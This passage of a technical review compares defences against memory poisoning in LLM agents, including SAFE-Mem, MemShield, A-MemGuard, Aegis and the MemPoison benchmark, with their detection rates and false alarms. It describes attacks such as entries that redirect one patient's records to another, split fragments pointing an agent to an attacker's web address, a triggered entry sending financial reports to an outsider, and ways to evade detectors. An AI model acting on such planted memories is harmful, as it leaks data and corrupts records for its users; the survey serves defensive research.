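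SAFE-Mem sorts claims into five levels by how much they can bind the agent: description, attribute, preference, rule and permission. A claim from a web page, email or tool output can serve only as a description of what the source said, unless the user explicitly asks the agent to keep it. The user's own words can serve at any level. For each request, a language model chooses the required level from the request alone. The system removes claims below that level before ranking, so they can't displace claims that qualify.

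On MPBench, SAFE-Mem reduced attack success from 26.7% to 2.6% with GPT-5.6-terra and from 49.8% to 6.2% with GPT-4o-mini. Recall of things the user had asked the agent to remember was about 86% with both models, higher than with no defence. Li and colleagues then rewrote the attacks to imitate the user or to ask the assistant to remember them. This changed attack success against SAFE-Mem by at most 1.4 percentage points, because the trust level depends on the channel and the user's own words.

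In a further test, showing the model an unsuitable claim with a warning label, instead of withholding it, raised attack success from 2.6% to 6.2% with GPT-5.6-terra and from 6.2% to 19.6% with GPT-4o-mini. So a label helps, especially with a stronger model, but withholding the claim works better.

SAFE-Mem doesn't fully avoid the problem in Corpus N. A question such as "How many playlists do I have?" asks for an attribute of the user. If the correct number came from a music service's tool, SAFE-Mem would treat it as a description and probably withhold it, unless the user had asked the agent to remember it. SAFE-Mem can also missort requests. Its labels for whether a request needed more than a description matched human labels 85.3% of the time with GPT-4o-mini and 94.0% with GPT-5.6-terra.

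### Signs of coordinated writing

All of these rules depend on a correct trust label. Deshmukh, Das and Kiran (2026), in *MemShield*, look instead for signs that several retrieved entries came from one coordinated attack. Their first detector ignores the text and computes three numbers from the entries' metadata:

- **Burst:** the share of pairs written within a short time of each other.
- **Writer overlap:** 1 minus the number of different writers divided by the number of entries.
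- **Context overlap:** the largest share of entries with the same context tag, such as a session identifier.

In the MemShield example, the question is whether a vegan could eat a Reuben sandwich, which contains meat. The agent retrieves four entries. Three contain the answer "yes", and one writer stored them two seconds apart in the same session. The fourth is a genuine definition. Three of the six possible pairs are close in time, so the burst score is 0.50. Two writers stored the four entries, so writer overlap is also 0.50, and context overlap is 0.75. A logistic formula combines these into a score of 0.91, above the threshold of 0.78, and MemShield flags the batch without calling a language model.

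If the score is below the threshold, a language model judges each entry separately. The system flags the batch if the model gives any entry a high enough probability of being malicious, and otherwise accepts it. Deshmukh and colleagues set the judge's threshold using 30 clean batches, which should keep its false-positive rate at or below 0.05 + 1/31, or about 8.2%.

The MemShield tests covered 48 combinations of model, retriever and dataset. The judge alone caught 38% of poisoned batches on average. With Mistral-7B it caught none, because the model gave nearly every entry a high probability and the threshold rose to 1. The metadata detector alone caught 99%, and so did the full system, so the judge added almost nothing to detection in the main tests. The full system made 67.8% fewer calls to the judge than the judge-only version.

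The false positive rate averaged 9.6% according to the conference slides, above the 8.2% bound, although Deshmukh and Das describe the result in their abstract as within it. That bound covers only the judge. The metadata detector has its own threshold, set so that about 5% of clean batches exceed it, so the combined rate could reach about 13%.

MemShield needs at least two poisoned entries in the same batch, and it works best if they share a writer, a time and a context. It caught 73% of batches with two poisoned entries and 93% of those with three. It caught 73% when attackers changed writers, 87% when they spread out the timestamps, and 47% when they disguised the writer, time and context together. Decay would do little to discourage attackers from spreading out their writes, because with a 30-day half-life an entry loses only about 2% of its trust in a day.

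The metadata would be less informative in a personal assistant. Suppose a user plans a holiday in one evening, and the assistant stores four notes about it. All four have the same writer, time and session, so the burst and context scores are 1 and writer overlap is 0.75, all higher than in the sandwich attack. A developer could raise the threshold to accept such batches, but that would also let many attacks through. The method seems better suited to a store that many users or agents share.

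### Agreement between memories

A false entry can sometimes be detected because it leads to a different conclusion from the others. *A-MemGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) has the model work through the query once for each retrieved entry, using only that entry and the current conversation. The system turns each line of reasoning into a chain of people, things and the relations between them. A language model then writes a consensus plan from all the chains, compares each chain with it, and drops the entries whose chains disagree.

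For example, an injected memory might contain advice to prioritise emails that look urgent. The advice seems harmless until a phishing email arrives. Reasoning from the injected memory then leads to prioritising the phishing email, while reasoning from most other memories doesn't, so A-MemGuard drops the memory and saves its reasoning as a "lesson". Before acting, the agent compares its plan with past lessons and revises the plan if it resembles one of them.

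The abstract of *A-MemGuard* reports that the defence cuts attack success by over 95%. This matches the drop in how often injected entries survived retrieval in the medical-records agent, from 100% to about 2% or less. The reduction in completed attacks was smaller. With GPT-4o-mini, AgentPoison's success rate on the same agent fell from 100% to 36.17% with one retriever and 12.77% with another. On StrategyQA, attack success against one Llama agent fell only from 48.14% to 42.85%. MINJA's average success rate on another set of questions fell from 66.7% to 25.6% with GPT-4o-mini.

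Retrieving more entries made A-MemGuard more effective. In a test with Llama, attack success fell from 42.13% with two entries to 4.25% with eight. But in Sunil and colleagues' experiment, retrieving more entries raised attack success because some of the extra ones were malicious. Extra entries help A-MemGuard when they are genuine, because each adds a vote against the false one. Wei and colleagues assume that only a small fraction of stored entries are malicious, but the vote depends on the few that a query retrieves.

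An attacker can therefore try to win the vote by repetition. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026) describes an attack, FARMA, that floods the store with consistent forged entries until they become the consensus. Li and colleagues tested A-MemGuard against attacks that repeat their message in different words. With five copies, it reduced attack success only from 76.5% to 68.1% on GPT-4o-mini, but from 36.7% to 14.2% on GPT-5.6-terra.

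A true entry can also be in the minority. If a user mentioned their old address, Mill Lane, in three old sessions and their new address only once, the consensus is Mill Lane, and A-MemGuard may drop the correct address. Decay could help by removing the old entries before the vote.

*When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) argues that A-MemGuard doesn't apply to memories made of plain facts, because they contain no reasoning to compare. That may be too strong. When Li and colleagues ran A-MemGuard on extracted facts, it cut the attack success rate from 26.7% to 13.1% with GPT-5.6-terra, though only from 49.8% to 41.0% with GPT-4o-mini. It also damaged ordinary recall. On LoCoMo, with no attack, accuracy fell from 50.2% to 38.1% with GPT-5.6-terra and from 50.4% to 19.7% with Claude Haiku 5.5. Many stored facts, such as a detail that someone mentioned once in a long conversation, have no other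 entry to support them. The extra reasoning also increased the number of model calls by 88% in a full run of MPBench.

A-MemGuard reasons from one entry at a time, so it may also miss a claim that an attacker has split across several entries. *MemPoison* gives the example of three statements: a company has two deployment environments, the new one is faster, and the new one has a certain web address, which belongs to the attacker. Each entry looks plausible alone, and the harm appears only when the agent combines them.

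Some filters treat agreement as a warning sign instead. *Consistency Is the Attack Surface* (2026) tests CoordGuard, one such filter for document retrieval, which flags passages whose embeddings form a suspiciously tight cluster. It can wrongly flag genuine evidence from a single source. In tests without an attack, 80% of the questions where CoordGuard lowered accuracy had all their supporting passages in the flagged cluster.

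MemShield and A-MemGuard could in principle each catch attacks that the other misses. MemShield has nothing to compare a single false entry with, but A-MemGuard may outvote it. Five copies of the entry may win that vote but leave a burst of writes in the metadata for MemShield to detect. Deshmukh and colleagues expect their metadata detector to combine well with defences that examine content, but they report no test with A-MemGuard. An attacker could also spread the copies over several accounts and days to avoid the burst. Running both filters would also remove more genuine entries than running either one alone.

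## Pattern filters and how they combine with trust and decay

A pattern filter can stop an entry that contains known attack wording, whatever the entry's trust score. Most of its rules are keywords or regular expressions, which are templates that match many similar pieces of text. For their medical-records agent, Sunil and colleagues list keywords such as "Knowledge:", "refer" and "ignore previous". For stored entries they add templates such as "Refer X to Y", to catch instructions that redirect one patient's identifier to another's. As a regular expression, this template might be:

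`refer .+ to .+`

Here `.+` stands for any text. The rule also matches "Refer patient to cardiology", an ordinary line in hospital notes. Unless it requires "refer" to be a whole word, it matches "prefer tablets to injections" too. It also misses most versions of the attack. Sunil and colleagues used 50 wordings of the malicious instruction in their experiments, and only one has this form. Others tell the agent to "map", "merge" or "alias" the two identifiers. The bare keyword "refer" would match 12 of the 50, mostly because they contain "reference".

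Such rules are attractive mainly because they are fast. In Karunanidhi's tests, a rule-based filter took tens of microseconds per entry, compared with about 200 milliseconds for detectors that run a small language model. A developer can therefore apply rules to every entry at write time and again at retrieval.

### Screening for injected instructions

Aegis, the memory layer made by Karunanidhi's company, screens each new entry in four stages:

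1. Check the entry's length, structure and encoding.
2. Look for secrets and personal data, such as passwords, API keys and card numbers.
3. Apply rules for known attack wording, such as commands to ignore earlier instructions.
4. Ask a language model to classify the text. This stage runs only if the entry comes from an untrusted or unknown channel, if other agents will share it, or if the third stage found something suspicious but let it through.

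Karunanidhi compared Aegis with other filters on 263 direct injections, which openly tell the model what to do, and 250 indirect ones, which sit inside content such as a tool's output. A third set had 339 harmless sentences containing words common in attacks.

| Filter | Direct injections caught | Indirect injections caught | Harmless sentences flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple regular expressions | 14.4% | 0% | 1.5% |
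| Aegis, stages 1–3 | 14.4% | 62.0% | 1.5% |
| Aegis, all stages, with Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.1% | 83.2% | 3.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 alone | 75.7% | 93.2% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 82.9% | 67.2% | 4.1% |
| ProtectAI DeBERTa v2 | 41.4% | 66.0% | 42.8% |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | 22.8% | 0% | 6.5% |

The injection rules contributed less than the second row suggests. Without a language model, Aegis caught 155 indirect injections, all through its secrets detector, which reacted to strings that looked like passwords or keys. The injection rules caught no indirect injections, and on direct injections they did no better than the simple regular expressions.

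DeBERTa is a small language model that developers train to recognise attacks. The DeBERTa detector in the table caught more attacks than the rules did, but it also flagged 42.8% of the harmless sentences. It seems to have learned to react to certain words, so an agent with this filter would struggle to remember a conversation about computer security.

False alarms matter even on ordinary text, because attacks are rare. On a set of ordinary instructions, the full Aegis pipeline flagged about 0.1% and the DeBERTa detector 3.9%. At those rates, if an agent stored 10,000 entries and ten were indirect injections, Aegis would catch about eight of the injections and flag about ten harmless entries. The DeBERTa detector would catch about seven and flag about 390 harmless entries.

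On all three measures, Claude Haiku 4.5 alone did at least as well as the pipeline that included it. This is odd because Aegis flags an entry if any stage does. Presumably the model uses different instructions or a stricter threshold as the classifier stage than it does alone. The cheaper stages still save money and time when they let the system skip the model call.

These detection rates are for attackers who didn't adapt, so a determined attacker would probably be detected less often. Karunanidhi built a test in which the attacker rewords the text after each failure, but didn't finish running it.

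### Why plain false statements pass

The same pipeline rejected none of the 360 false entries in Karunanidhi's poisoning experiment. They came through an untrusted channel, so under Aegis's rules the language model should have examined them as well. But the entries were ordinary sentences with a wrong detail, like the false Spotify playlist count, and contained no instructions, secrets or unusual wording.

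Karunanidhi argues that a better filter of the same kind wouldn't help. This seems right, although the experiment covers only one product. But the store may already contain the missing information. If a trusted entry gives the correct number of playlists, a filter could detect the contradiction, even if it couldn't always tell which entry was correct.

*MemPoison* tests a simple check of this kind. It compares each new entry with the trusted ones already in the store and calculates a risk:

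risk = 0.45 × overlap + 0.35 × mismatch + 0.20 × update wording

Overlap measures how many words the two entries share. Mismatch means they contain different email addresses, web domains or similar identifiers. Update wording means words such as "replace" or "switch". The check rejects the entry if the risk exceeds 0.58.

Suppose the last two terms are each 0 or 1, and the store holds a supplier's email address for invoices. A message that says to replace it with another scores 0.55 before counting any overlap, so an overlap of 7% is enough for rejection. The check would also reject a genuine message from a supplier whose address had changed. The false playlist entry has no such identifier and no update wording, so its risk can't exceed 0.45, and it would pass even if it repeated a trusted entry word for word apart from the number.

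### Harm that appears only later

Some entries are harmless when the agent stores them and harmful when it uses them. *MemPoison* sorts its 1,227 test cases into three levels:

- **Direct:** a single entry is false or malicious from the start, for example one that says a company's software interface has moved to the attacker's web address.
- **Split:** several entries look plausible separately, and the agent reaches the attacker's conclusion when it combines them.
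- **Triggered:** an entry has no effect until a certain task comes up. For example, it may tell the agent to send a hidden copy of the month-end financial report to an outside address.

The triggered entries resemble the sleeper memories that Pulipaka and colleagues planted. The benchmark covered ten language models and three ways of storing memories, with three entries retrieved per query. The table gives the attack success rate. The last row is for a write-time version of Sunil and colleagues' memory checks, without decay or read-time filtering.

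| Defence | All attacks | Direct | Split | Triggered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.6% | 45.4% | 51.7% | 76.7% |
| Lower ranking for less trusted channels (read time) | 52.4% | 43.7% | 17.0% | 71.8% |
| Consistency check (write time) | 20.1% | 4.8% | 22.5% | 27.8% |
| Filter for unusual content (write time) | 43.4% | 41.1% | 20.4% | 54.1% |
| The three defences above together | 10.7% | 3.9% | 11.6% | 14.2% |
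| Language-model judge (write time) | 17.8% | 12.1% | 22.4% | 19.2% |
| Adapted memory checks (write time) | 27.3% | 8.4% | 29.8% | 37.0% |

The consistency check stopped about 90% of the direct attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, but only 56% of the split ones and 64% of the triggered ones. Triggered entries passed the write-time defences, reached the model and caused the wrong answer in 47% of cases on average, compared with 26% for direct attacks. Removing the planted entries from the retrieved set corrected between 89% and 96% of the corrupted answers, so the entries clearly caused the harm.

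*MemPoison* describes this as a structural blind spot in write-time defences, which seems too strong for triggered attacks. The language-model judge stopped about three-quarters of them without seeing the later task, roughly the same share as for direct attacks. An order to copy financial reports to an outsider looks suspicious regardless of when it is triggered. Split attacks fit the description better, but a filter with a list of the company's approved web addresses could still reject the one fragment that contains the attacker's address.

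Split attacks also have a weakness at read time, because they fail if a defence keeps out even one fragment. If there are three fragments and the agent retrieves three entries, the fragments must fill all three places. This probably explains why lowering the rank of less trusted channels cut split attacks from 51.7% to 17.0% but barely affected direct ones, which need only one place. An agent that retrieved 15 entries would presumably get less protection.

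Filtering out unusual text is a poor substitute for either kind of check. In the benchmark, filtering entries by perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model, reduced attack success only to 58.6% and lowered accuracy without an attack from 94.4% to 61.3%. Genuine technical notes contain many odd strings, such as server names, while the planted entries were written in ordinary sentences.

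The other defences in the table kept clean accuracy at about 93% or 94%, but for the consistency check and the filter for unusual content, this is weak evidence about false alarms. In the clean runs, the agent stored only background entries, which those two filters admit automatically, so they had no genuine updates to reject.

### One defence with all three mechanisms

Sunil and colleagues use all three mechanisms to protect their medical-records agent, which answers questions by writing code that searches the records. The agent saves each question, some background knowledge and the code as an example for later. The defence acts at four points:

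1. **Before the agent runs,** a filter checks the question for suspicious keywords and control characters. If the keywords don't settle the matter, a language model classifies the question. The system skips a high-risk question entirely.
2. **After the agent answers,** a second check looks for dangerous code, such as commands that delete files or open network connections, and can ask a language model whether the code is relevant to the question. Each failed check takes a fixed amount off a trust score.
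3. **Before the system stores the example,** it adjusts the score by comparing the answer with the correct one in the dataset and searching for templates such as "Refer X to Y". It can also run the code again in isolation. It stores only examples with a high enough score and no critical failure.
4. **When a later question arrives,** the system lowers each stored score according to age and drops entries below the cut-off. It searches the remaining entries for attack templates and ranks them by similarity and trust.

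Sunil and colleagues ran this defence against 101 malicious queries, once with GPT-4o-mini and once with Gemini-2.0-Flash. In each run, the same model served as both the agent and its guard.

With GPT-4o-mini, the system rejected all 23 candidate entries that reached the memory layer. Their trust scores averaged 0.28, and none exceeded 0.4. Only two came from the malicious queries, so the other 21 were presumably genuine. The guard had probably stopped many of the other 99 malicious queries earlier, but the results don't include a count.

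*MemPoison* includes a control that rejects every new memory entry, whether malicious or not. This reduced attack success to 3.7%, but the agent's accuracy was 2.2% on tasks that required genuine new information.

With Gemini-2.0-Flash, the system stored 82 of 151 candidates, all with a perfect trust score of 1.0, and rejected the other 69, which scored between 0.28 and 0.40. Of the 82 stored entries, 54 were malicious and only 28 were genuine, so the wide gap in scores did not separate malicious entries from genuine ones.

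The paper doesn't break down the 69 rejected entries. The total of 151 is consistent with 101 malicious queries and 50 ordinary ones. If that was the split, the system stored 53% of the malicious entries and 56% of the ordinary ones, so its trust score was almost useless for telling them apart.

### How the attacks passed the filter

The 54 malicious entries are surprising because they contained "Knowledge:", a keyword on the input filter's list. The paper uses these "Knowledge:" instructions to identify the entries as malicious. A filter that blocked every query with that keyword would have stopped all 54.

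Sunil and colleagues don't explain why the queries passed. A single keyword may only have prompted the filter to consult the language model, and Gemini may have found the request plausible. Another possible reason is that genuine examples in this agent's memory also have a section headed "Knowledge:", so a check on the finished record that treated the word as a warning would reject everything.

Neither explanation accounts for the templates. The paper's sample attack tells the agent to refer patient A to patient B, not to use patient A anymore and to use patient B instead. That matches all three templates listed for the memory layer. If the other attacks had similar wording, the template search should have caught many of them. Failed checks lower the score, so a perfect 1.0 suggests that no check counted against these entries.

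The comparison with correct answers should have made the defence stronger in the test than it would be in a hospital, where a deployed agent has no correct answers to compare against. The defence still gave 54 malicious entries full trust.

The experiments also don't test decay. In the first run, there was nothing in memory to decay. In the second, all 82 entries still scored 1.0, so they can hardly have aged, and a simulation of retrieval showed that a cut-off of 0.5 would exclude none of them. So neither run could show the "self-healing" that Sunil and colleagues expected from decay. They also planned to measure attack success with parts of the defence switched off, but reported no such comparison.

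### Layers that share a mistake

Several imperfect defences can work well together if they miss different attacks. If their failures are independent, the share of attacks that passes all of them is the product of the shares that pass each one:

share that passes all = share that passes A × share that passes B × share that passes C

Three filters that each miss 20% of attacks would together miss 0.8% if their misses were independent. If all three relied on the same judgement, they would miss the same attacks, and the total would stay at 20%.

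The results in *MemPoison* allow a rough test of whether three defences act independently, because the benchmark ran them separately and together. For direct attacks, the consistency check cut the success rate from 45.4% to 4.8%, leaving about 11% of the original successes. Ranking less trusted channels lower left 96%, and filtering unusual content left 91%. If the defences are independent, multiplying these shares by the original 45.4% gives an expected success rate of 4.2% for all three together.

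| Attack | Expected if the defences fail independently | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 4.2% | 3.9% |
| Split | 2.9% | 11.6% |
| Triggered | 18.3% | 14.2% |

The combination did about as well as expected on direct attacks and somewhat better on triggered ones, but split attacks succeeded four times as often as expected. Each defence alone stopped more than half of the split attacks, but they seem to have stopped many of the same ones. The rates are averages over ten models and three kinds of store, so the calculation is approximate. Still, combined defences clearly protect less in some cases than their separate results suggest.

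In the defence by Sunil and colleagues, the storage threshold, the starting point for decay, the cut-off and the ranking all use the same trust score, so much of the failure was shared. When Gemini gave a malicious entry a score of 1.0, the error carried through to every later step. Using one model as both agent and guard makes shared failure more likely, because an argument that works on the model in one role may well work on it in the other. Sunil and colleagues conclude that the defence filtered for confidence instead of security.

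A second layer helps more if it uses different evidence from the first. The metadata detector by Deshmukh and colleagues checks who wrote the entries and when, so clever wording doesn't affect it. Sunil and colleagues suggest checking each redirected patient identifier against a fixed database. If the hospital's patient register doesn't show that two identifiers were merged, the system can reject the entry, however plausible its explanation sounds.

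Help Net Security's *OWASP Agent Memory Guard* describes a free tool that combines pattern detectors with a record of the type of source each entry came from. The tool can also save snapshots of the memory and roll back to them, which helps if an attack gets past both. Its benchmark has 40 attack texts, all chosen by hand, so it can't show how the tool would perform against attacks its developers didn't think of.

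### Running the filter again at read time

A filter that applies the same rules to the same text gets the same result, so a second check at read time is useful only if something has changed since the first. The most likely change is to the rules. If a developer learns about a new attack and adds a template for it, the read-time filter will block matching entries already in the store.

Decay limits the damage while the developer is still unaware of the attack. Take the malicious entry that two queries a day retrieve and that decay removes after 30 days:

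| Day the developer adds the rule | Uses without decay | Uses with decay |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 20 |
| 30 | 60 | 60 |
| 90 | 180 | 60 |
| Never | No limit | 60 |

Decay makes no difference if the developer reacts within 30 days, but it matters for attacks that take longer to discover or that nobody discovers. The rule makes up for a weakness of decay because it also blocks a copy with a newer date, provided the copy keeps the telltale wording.

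A developer could scan the whole store once whenever the rules change, instead of filtering at every retrieval. At 50 microseconds per entry, scanning 100,000 entries takes five seconds. A detector that needs 200 milliseconds per entry would take over five hours, so checking only the retrieved entries makes more sense for slower methods.

A read-time filter can also use the current query and the other retrieved entries, which aren't available at write time. A-MemGuard, the defence by Wei and colleagues, relies on both. But a keyword filter gains little from them, because three individually harmless sentences contain no attack wording even side by side. The system needs a language model or a rule about which addresses are allowed to detect that together they send the company's software to an attacker's address.

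### Decay and a wrong score of 1.0

Decay alone could not have repaired the memory in the Gemini run. Its 54 malicious and 28 genuine entries had the same trust score and presumably about the same age, so a rule based on trust and age would treat them identically and never increase the genuine share. With a cut-off of 0.5, all 82 entries would disappear together, after 30 days if the half-life were 30 days or by the next day if it were one day.

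A pattern filter could provide the extra signal the system needs to separate the two groups. Filters now usually either block an entry or let it in with full trust. This works poorly for a rule like "refer", which matches both attacks and ordinary medical notes. A developer could instead use a weak match to lower the entry's base trust. With a base trust of 0.6 instead of 1.0, an entry would reach the cut-off after about eight days instead of 30.

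A false alarm would then shorten a genuine note's life instead of deleting it at once, and a missed attack would have about a quarter of the time to act. In the Gemini run, this would have worked only if the filter had responded to its own keyword. It wouldn't help with plain false statements, which contain no pattern for the filter to match. Neither Sunil and colleagues nor *MemPoison* tests such a rule.

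### Write time or read time

Lin and colleagues argue in an earlier version of their survey that developers can't secure long-term memory with checks only at retrieval or when the agent acts. Security must depend on what the system does when it stores an entry, including recording its source, keeping earlier versions and setting rules for how long to retain it. Without those records, nobody can trace a malicious entry to its origin, find the summaries that contain it or restore the memory to its earlier state.

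Lin and colleagues mainly want the system to record where an entry came from. It can record that a claim came from a web page without knowing whether the claim is true. If the system doesn't record the source, a later check may have no way to find it. The 360 false statements that passed Aegis and the split and triggered attacks in *MemPoison* don't count against this view, because they show that a filter often can't judge at write time whether an entry is safe, which is a different task from recording its source.

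Karunanidhi's experiment supports this division of work. Aegis couldn't detect the false statements when it stored them, but it labelled their channel as untrusted. With the corrected ranking weights, that label recovered part of the lost accuracy.

A good label helps only if the rule that uses it at read time is effective. The channel-based ranking in *MemPoison* multiplies an entry's relevance by 1.0 if it was part of the original background, 0.7 if it came from a user, 0.4 if it came from a tool and 0.3 if it came from another agent. A tool entry with a relevance of 0.9 scores 0.36, still ahead of a background entry with a relevance of 0.35. Since a direct attack needs only one of the three places, this modest penalty reduced attack success by less than two percentage points. The write-time consistency check reduced it by about 41 points. Checking entries as they arrive is therefore worthwhile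 when an attack contradicts something the system already trusts, but it can't be the only defence.

Lin and colleagues also say that no single intervention point can break the whole attack chain. A later version of their survey describes three decisions that remain after retrieval: whether an entry is suitable for the current request, whether the retrieved entries are compatible with one another, and whether the agent may carry out the resulting action. For example, a company's old refund policy is suitable for an audit of last year's refunds but not for a customer who asks for a refund today. The entry is genuine and comes from a trusted source in both cases, so the system can't determine whether to use it until it receives the request.

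## Effects on performance when nothing is attacking

A defence has to check every entry, and in most stores nearly all entries are genuine. Researchers calculate the attack success rate only from attacks, so it doesn't measure the effect on ordinary use, and a memory that rejects everything would score very well. False alarms can greatly reduce performance on ordinary tasks. On AgentDojo, a detector for malicious instructions cut GPT-4o's success on these tasks from 69.0% to 41.5%.

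Bhowmik (2026), in *The Price of Safety*, cites that result and measures three costs of memory defences on harmless conversations:

- The accuracy change is the agent's accuracy with the defence minus its accuracy without it, on the same questions.
- The false quarantine rate is the number of genuine items that the defence blocks or drops, divided by the number it judges.
- The token overhead is the number of tokens the defence uses, divided by the number the undefended agent uses.

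Accuracy has to be compared on the same questions because some conversations are much harder than others. Bhowmik's undefended agent answered between 48.5% and 80.0% of questions correctly, depending on the conversation, a range far larger than the effect of any defence in the study.

### A model that judges every retrieved memory

Bhowmik asked 255 questions about the first 150 messages of five LoCoMo conversations. Of these, 200 had an answer in the text, and the other 55 tested whether the agent would decline to answer when it had no evidence. One small model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, extracted the memories, answered the questions and ran the defences that needed a model. Bhowmik ran each set-up three times. The accuracy changes below are for the 200 answerable questions.

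| Defence | Accuracy change (points) | False quarantine rate | Token overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular expressions, at write time | +0.7 | 0% | 0% |
| Provenance check, at write time | +0.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Model judges each message, at write time | +4.7 | 0.4% | 1.5% |
| Model judges each retrieved memory, at read time | +0.6 | 2.2% | 3.0% |
| All four | +4.7 | 0.4% at write time, 1.3% at read time | 4.5% |

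The first two defences never blocked anything, so their small gains are noise. The write-time model's gain of 4.7 points is probably not a real benefit either. The model blocked one message in each of three conversations, which changed the memories that the agent extracted from later messages. The accuracy scores with and without the model therefore come from different memory stores, which can differ by chance. In one conversation, accuracy rose by 6.1 and 9.1 points with the two defences that blocked nothing.

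The read-time filter is the closest of the four to trust-aware retrieval. For each question, the agent fetched ten memories, and the model judged separately whether each was trustworthy. The filter dropped 169 of 7,650 memories (2.2%), and 14.9% of questions lost at least one. Bhowmik and an outside annotator reviewed 50 of the drops and found grounds in the memory's content for only two. Of the other 48, 26 removed a memory that was relevant to the question.

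Accuracy still changed by only +0.6 points (95% interval −2.6 to +3.8). The agent answered correctly without the filter and wrongly with it in only three of the 26 relevant cases. The model often had enough other evidence, or would have got the answer wrong anyway. This is somewhat reassuring for a chat assistant, but less so for an agent that has only one entry recording an allergy.

The filter also repeats its errors because it judges a memory each time the agent retrieves it. It dropped each distrusted memory 2.4 times on average. It had to judge short fragments without the question or the message that the memory came from. Bhowmik suggests supplying both, which would use more tokens, but hasn't tested this.

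The study was too small to detect a modest loss. Edogun and colleagues give an approximate formula for the smallest accuracy change that a paired test can detect:

smallest detectable change ≈ 1.96 × √(d / n)

Here n is the number of questions and d is the share that only one of the two versions answers correctly. The read-time filter changed the result on ten of the 200 questions, so d is 0.05 and the smallest detectable change is about 3.1 points. Detecting a loss of one point would take about 1,900 questions.

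A detectable loss in performance can have causes other than the defence. In an earlier version of the study, Bhowmik reported that the read-time filter lowered performance by 4.4 points. However, the filter and the agent it protected had accidentally run on GPT-4o-mini, while the undefended agent ran on Gemini. When Bhowmik ran GPT-4o-mini with no defence, the change of model alone accounted for 2.9 of the 4.4 points.

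The token overhead would presumably be higher for an agent that reads its memory more often than it writes to it. Bhowmik's agent called a model for each of 750 messages per run to extract memories, but answered only 255 questions. The filter makes ten extra model calls per question, and Bhowmik doesn't report how much time they add.

None of the four defences used decay or stored trust scores. The provenance check couldn't block anything, because LoCoMo doesn't record where messages came from and the system treated them all as the user's. The check didn't reduce performance, but that result can't be generalised to an agent that reads email or web pages. Such rules can greatly reduce performance there, as Karunanidhi found when all the true evidence came from untrusted channels and Singh found when true corrections came from them.

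### A defence tested on a simulated work week

*When Agents Remember Too Much* includes outside sources and tests a defence named AM-Sentry on five memory systems, each with four language models. Each agent processed a simulated work week of 32 emails and calendar invitations, then answered questions and carried out tasks. Some of the questions and tasks depended on facts that had changed during the week, such as a deadline that was extended.

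AM-Sentry can screen memories at retrieval, and it has three policies for deciding what to save:

1. The loosest policy asks a model whether a memory is likely to be useful.
2. The middle policy has the model score the memory's origin, reliability, type and usefulness, and applies fixed formulas to the scores.
3. The strictest policy uses a seven-point checklist. It rejects any memory that looks capable of causing harm, and a second model checks whether an attacker has manipulated the first.

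Without a defence, about 60% of attacks changed the agent's behaviour. With the strictest policy and the retrieval screen, the average was below 12% for three of the models and 20% for the fourth, Llama 3.1 8B. When nothing was attacking, the defence reduced performance only slightly in most cases. For A-MEM, the system studied most closely, answer scores fell by 0.01 to 0.04 on a word-overlap scale from 0 to 1.

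Some combinations of model and memory system lost more performance than others. Llama rejected many legitimate memories even under the loosest policy, so its performance fell in steps as the defence became stricter. ExpeL, which stores examples of past tasks instead of facts, also tended to do worse under stricter policies. A defence that works with little loss of performance on one model and memory system may therefore need testing again on another.

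The middle policy's formula helps to explain why it costs so little:

vulnerability = type × (1 − origin)

The policy scores each memory's vulnerability from its type and origin, and rejects the memory if the score is 0.6 or more. The type value is 1 for an instruction, 0.1 for contact information and 0 for a fact. The origin value is 1 for the user and 0.2 for an untrusted email. An instruction in an untrusted email scores 0.8 and is rejected, but a false email address for a colleague scores 0.08 and passes. A fact always scores 0, whoever sent it. The policy can still reject a fact that seems useless or unreliable, but it keeps most genuine facts and most false ones. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, it stored between 70% and 84% of the malicious memories.

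The strictest policy is much better at stopping attacks, but it may be more likely to reject genuine changes. Its checklist covers whether a memory could redirect the user's messages, and a real change of email address could do that just as a false one could. The reported scores average over changed and unchanged facts, so worse performance on the changed ones might not show. The store covered only five days, which is too short to show how the defence would affect old memories, and AM-Sentry has no decay rule.

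### Does decay help or hurt ordinary answers?

Three studies compared a memory system with and without decay in its ranking, and their results look contradictory.

Edogun and colleagues found that ranking by decay weight lowered "answer reachability" by 5.3 points. They don't define this measure, but it is presumably how often the retrieved facts include the answer. They report the number of questions and a p-value for their other negative results, but not for this one. They concluded that decay should control only what the system stores, but they didn't test the system without decay, so there is no evidence that it improves storage either.

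*LiCoMemory* (Huang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite with a memory system that links facts in a graph. Removing temporal weighting cut accuracy on LongMemEval from 80.8% to 51.9% for questions about updated facts, and from 71.4% to 48.9% for questions about dates and the order of events.

Bhandari and colleagues, whose system estimates how quickly each memory becomes outdated, found that decay had almost no effect on average accuracy. Removing it lowered accuracy from 37.1% to 35.8% on a test they created.

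| Study | How decay enters the ranking | Questions | Effect of including decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edogun and colleagues | Added to a score based on search rank | Anything said in a long conversation | −5.3 points of "answer reachability" |
| Huang and colleagues | Multiplied by similarity | Facts that changed | +28.9 points |
| Huang and colleagues | Multiplied by similarity | Dates and order of events | +22.5 points |
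| Bhandari and colleagues | Added to similarity and other signals | Short-lived and lasting facts, after various delays | +1.3 points |

The type of question probably explains much of the difference. When a user's address has changed, the old and new entries match the question almost equally well and the new one is right, so even a slight preference for new entries helps. LoCoMo's questions are mostly about things that someone said once. The right entry may be anywhere in the conversation, and a preference for new entries can only push old ones down the ranking.

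The formulas also differ greatly in strength. In Edogun and colleagues' system, an ordinary fact that no search has retrieved falls below a weight of 0.1 after 46 turns. By the end of a 500-turn conversation, all such facts from the first 454 turns have fallen below that weight. Among ordinary facts, ranking by weight therefore favours those from the last tenth of the conversation, regardless of the question.

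A small bonus can have a large effect in this system because the scores are close together. The top result in one of its search lists gets 1/61, or about 0.0164, and the thirteenth gets 1/73, or about 0.0137. If the system added 0.003 times the decay weight to each score, a fresh fact in thirteenth place would score about the same as a fact in first place whose weight had fallen to 0.1.

Huang and colleagues use a much gentler curve:

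weight = e^(−(age / median age)^0.1)

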